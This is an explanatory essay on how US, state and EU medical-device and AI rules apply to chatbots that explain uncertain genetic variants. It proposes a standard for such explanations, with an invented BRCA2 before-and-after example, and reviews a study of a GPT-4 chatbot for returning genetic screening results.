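Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document reissued on January 29, interprets the four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyze medical images or certain kinds of signals or patterns. It must work with ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently check the basis for them.

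AI explanations for patients fail the third condition. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Software that works out the clinical meaning of variants from sequencing data fails the first condition, even if only doctors use it. But a tool for doctors may use a BRCA1 result already in the medical record, for example to suggest more frequent mammograms.

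The fourth condition exists partly because of automation bias. FDA trusts professionals to resist it if they have time and can see the evidence. Lay users usually can't evaluate the evidence, so giving software for them the same exemption would make little sense.

However, FDA doesn't review everything that meets the definition of a device. It chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk software, and the guidance refers makers of patient tools to older policies for details. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA withdrew one of these policies, a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software, on January 7. Three weeks later, the reissued guidance still listed it. Unlike the statute, the guidance isn't legally binding.

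A separate guidance covers wellness products, which promote a healthy lifestyle without claiming to diagnose or treat a disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists weight management and relaxation among the permitted claims. An explanation of a BRCA2 variant would not qualify as a wellness product because it is about cancer.

| Tool | Likely position under US device law | Reason |
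|---|---|---|
| App that encourages healthy eating | Outside, or FDA does not enforce | Makes no claim about disease |
| Software that gives doctors treatment options and shows the evidence | Outside | Meets all four conditions |
| Software that interprets a file of variants for doctors | Device | Analyzes genetic patterns |
| App that advises patients on their own results | Device, though FDA may not enforce | Its users are not professionals |
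| General chatbot that someone asks about a VUS | Unclear | Depends on what the maker intends |
| Public research tool such as EVEE | Unclear | Depends on what the maker intends |

The main way for makers of general chatbots to avoid FDA regulation is to say that their products aren't intended for medical use. OpenAI and Microsoft both say that their health products are not for diagnosis or treatment. But the FDA judged 23andMe's intentions by what its website promised, and the agency could apply the same reasoning to a product that invites people to ask what their lab results mean. A disclaimer makes that case harder for the FDA to make but doesn't rule it out.

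Lawyers disagree about how much the January guidance changed. Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulation, while Sheppard Mullin calls FDA's recent activity a significant shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

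In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper bases risk on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An explanation of a VUS takes no action itself, so it could easily seem low-risk on the first measure. But lay readers in the skin-lesion experiment often followed a wrong explanation, so a tool that only informs people can still have a large effect on what they do.

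The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't want FDA to treat software as a device if it doesn't meet the legal definition. Doctors' groups want developers to be accountable for the safety of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). FDA had received hundreds of comments by November but had not yet written a policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

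### State and European rules

US state laws mostly require disclosure that AI is involved. Since January 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to say so and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional reviews first are exempt. A second California law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI tools from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. Texas requires healthcare providers to disclose their use of AI in treatment. None of these laws sets a standard for how well supported an explanation must be. California's message rule also doesn't cover the answer a patient gets by pasting a clinic's report into their own chatbot, because the clinic didn't generate it.

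The European Union regulates medical software for both doctors and patients, but only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose. Software that interprets genetic tests generally falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which puts human genetic testing in the second-highest of four risk classes, so an outside body must assess a new product before it goes on sale. The results of a self-test must be easy for users to understand, and the instructions must tell them not to make medical decisions without consulting a professional.

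The EU's AI Act treats AI in products that need such an assessment as high-risk. Among other things, it requires that the people overseeing the system can remain aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to medical products in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. A lighter rule, in force since August 2026, requires general chatbots to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI. It doesn't require them to tell a person who asks about a VUS how much of the explanation is a guess.

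### A candidate standard: what the explanation should contain

The 23andMe rules suit a fixed report on a few well-studied variants. A chatbot needs a different standard because it can write a new text about any variant for each request. The seven requirements proposed here draw on the 23andMe rules and on the failures in the earlier cases. Regulators could impose them without reviewing every product in advance, as they already do for consumer tests that show whether prospective parents carry a genetic disease. FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* describes these tests as exempt from review but subject to specific rules.

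An explanation should begin with the result's official status, including the laboratory's name for the class and the date of the report. People who read about a mechanism first may see the class as a formality. A program could check the opening lines of thousands of explanations against the reports. The official class may be out of date, and a tool that always defers to it could hide newer evidence. The tool can therefore present that evidence after the class, as something to raise with the laboratory.

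The explanation should separate established facts from the tool's own inferences. In the sentence "this variant removes a charge the protein needs", often only the loss of the charge is established. Geneticists could check whether a tool meets this requirement by tracing each claim in a sample of its explanations to a source and counting the guesses written as facts. The requirement would be hard to apply consistently because many claims, such as those based on a finding in mice, are partly established and partly inferred. Readers may also assume that anything not marked as a guess is certain, so a tool that marks only some of its guesses could make the rest more convincing.

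Lay users also need to be told plainly what not to do on the basis of the result. Telling them to consult a doctor is not enough, since some surgeons also treat a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) like a harmful mutation. A developer could test an explanation by showing it to people and asking which decisions the result justifies. For a VUS, at least 90% should answer that it justifies none by itself. Some readers might remember only the prohibition and turn down screening that their family history justifies, so the test should include people with a strong family history. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, general warnings mainly lowered trust, so specific instructions may work better.

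If there is a way to confirm the explanation, the tool should name it, as ChatGPT did when it suggested an antibody test to Lauren Bannon. Specialists could check a sample of explanations to see whether the suggested test exists and whether its result could count against the explanation. If there is no such test, as with the child's STRC variant, the tool should tell the user. Clinics may reasonably object that this will bring them many requests for tests of little value, so developers should measure how many requests their tools create and how many lead to a useful result.

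### What the developer should measure and maintain

Developers should calibrate a tool's confidence scores on the kind of cases it will be used for, because a score that is reliable for solved cases may not be for unsolved ones. A developer could record the tool's predictions for VUS and compare them with later classifications, separately for each gene or group of similar genes. If about 80% of the predictions are right, the developer would need roughly 60 resolved variants to measure that accuracy to within 10 percentage points. Most genes won't have that many for years, and the variants that laboratories resolve may not be typical.

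A chatbot held to this standard would have to withhold its estimate where people most want one, but it could still explain what the gene does. 23andMe already faces a similar restriction. If the company can't find samples from people with two copies of a very rare variant, it must not report that genotype.

Developers should also test explanations, including wrong ones, on lay users. In the skin-lesion experiment, a test that reported only average accuracy would have missed the harm. For a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), some participants could read an explanation with a deliberate error, such as an invented laboratory result. Researchers would record whether participants still call the variant uncertain and whether they would change their care. A study would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who would wrongly change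 their care.

Cost is the main objection to this test. Companies update their models every few months, and each update could make the results obsolete. Large companies could afford to repeat the test more easily than small ones, so the requirement might also reduce competition. A sensible compromise would be a short automated check after every update and a new study with lay users after major ones. The rules for 23andMe similarly require new data only when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Deciding how much harm is acceptable is harder. A fixed limit would be arbitrary, but publishing the losses alongside the gains would at least let regulators and clinics compare tools.

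Finally, the tool should notify users when a laboratory changes the class of a variant that the tool has explained to them, because the laboratory may not tell them. An auditor could alter some classes in a test copy of the database and count how many users receive a notice within a month. The tool must store who asked about which variant, which conflicts with privacy, so users should have to opt in. Notices could also cause false alarms, because laboratories sometimes disagree and a new entry from one doesn't change another's report. The notice should therefore tell users to ask the clinic whether their own result has changed.

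### A VUS explanation before and after

Here is an explanation of a VUS in BRCA2 of the kind that a chatbot might give (the variant and both texts are invented):

> Your BRCA2 variant replaces a negatively charged amino acid with a neutral one. This removes a charge the protein needs to repair DNA, so your cells are less able to prevent cancer. An AI model rates the variant 92% likely to be harmful. You should talk to your doctor about preventive options, including surgery. AI can make mistakes.

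The first sentence is true. The second presents a guess as a fact, and the third gives a number that nobody has calibrated for uncertain variants. The advice then assumes that both are right, and the laboratory's classification doesn't appear at all. A version that follows the standard might read:

> Your laboratory's report of March 3, 2026 lists this BRCA2 variant as uncertain, which means the evidence does not show whether it raises your risk of cancer. This result is not a reason to have surgery, skip screening or judge a relative's risk. Your own health and your family's history of cancer may still be reasons for extra care. The variant replaces a negatively charged building block of the protein with a neutral one. The protein may need the charge to repair DNA, but this is a guess, and a search found no laboratory test of this idea. A computer model gives the variant a high score, but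 nobody knows how often such scores are right for uncertain variants in this gene, and the score is not your chance of getting cancer. You could ask the clinic whether a test of the protein, or of relatives who have had cancer, could help to classify the variant. This explanation dates from December 5, 2026. You can choose to get a message if the laboratory changes the class.

The second version keeps the mechanism, which a curious reader may want and a specialist may be able to test. It leaves out the 92% because the developer in this example has no data on how often that score is right for similar variants. With such data, the text could include a number.

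The new version is about three times as long, and some people will stop reading early, so the instruction comes before the mechanism. The first two sentences and the instruction after them total about 40 words. A tool could show those first and the rest on request.

Nobody has tested this wording on readers. They might still remember "a high score" better than "uncertain", and if so, it would be better to leave the score out. Readers also can't tell from the text whether the developer has done the calibration and lay testing, so a regulator would need to see the data.

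### A chatbot with narrow limits

Another approach is to restrict what the chatbot can discuss. In *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results for Hereditary Cancer*, Coen, Del Fiol and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for a South Carolina program that offers free genetic screening to 100,000 people. At the time of the study, the program had returned 33,142 results, of which 588 (1.8%) showed a hereditary risk of breast and ovarian cancer, Lynch syndrome (which raises the risk of bowel and other cancers) or inherited high cholesterol.

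The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and could look up information in documents the team had chosen, including the program's website and the scripts its genetic counselors use. The team instructed it to use vocabulary suitable for a fifth grader and give no medical advice. If someone asked about anything except genetic testing or getting to a first counseling appointment, it had to decline with a set sentence. The team refined these instructions using 13 common questions from patients.

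Experts then rated the chatbot's answers for two invented patients, a woman with a BRCA1 mutation and a man with Lynch syndrome who had already had bowel cancer. The average score was 3.86 out of 5. Tone and usability scored highest, at 4.25 each. Accuracy about genetics scored 3.63, and accuracy about the program scored lowest, at 3.25, even though the team had supplied documents about the program. In one sample answer, the chatbot said the price of genetic screening "can vary widely" and depends on insurance, although the program's screening is free. The pleasant tone could make such mistakes harder for a patient to notice.

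The ban on medical advice was also hard to apply. When asked about treatment for someone with Lynch syndrome, the chatbot said it could not give personal medical advice, then recommended a colonoscopy every one to two years and mentioned preventive surgery. This is reasonable general information, and a chatbot that withheld it would be of little use. But a patient who had just received that diagnosis would probably take it as advice.

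The evaluation involved no patients, so it doesn't show whether people would understand the answers or what they would do next. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes with the same documents. Coen and colleagues want to try a hybrid design, in which fixed text covers the essential points and the language model answers only the remaining questions.

A hybrid would suit a VUS well. The classification and the instruction not to act on it are the same for nearly every patient, so a genetic counselor could write them once and the developer could test them on lay users, as 23andMe tested its reports. The language model would handle only the remaining questions, such as what the gene does. Its answers could still include an invented mechanism, so the developer would also have to test how readers respond to one.
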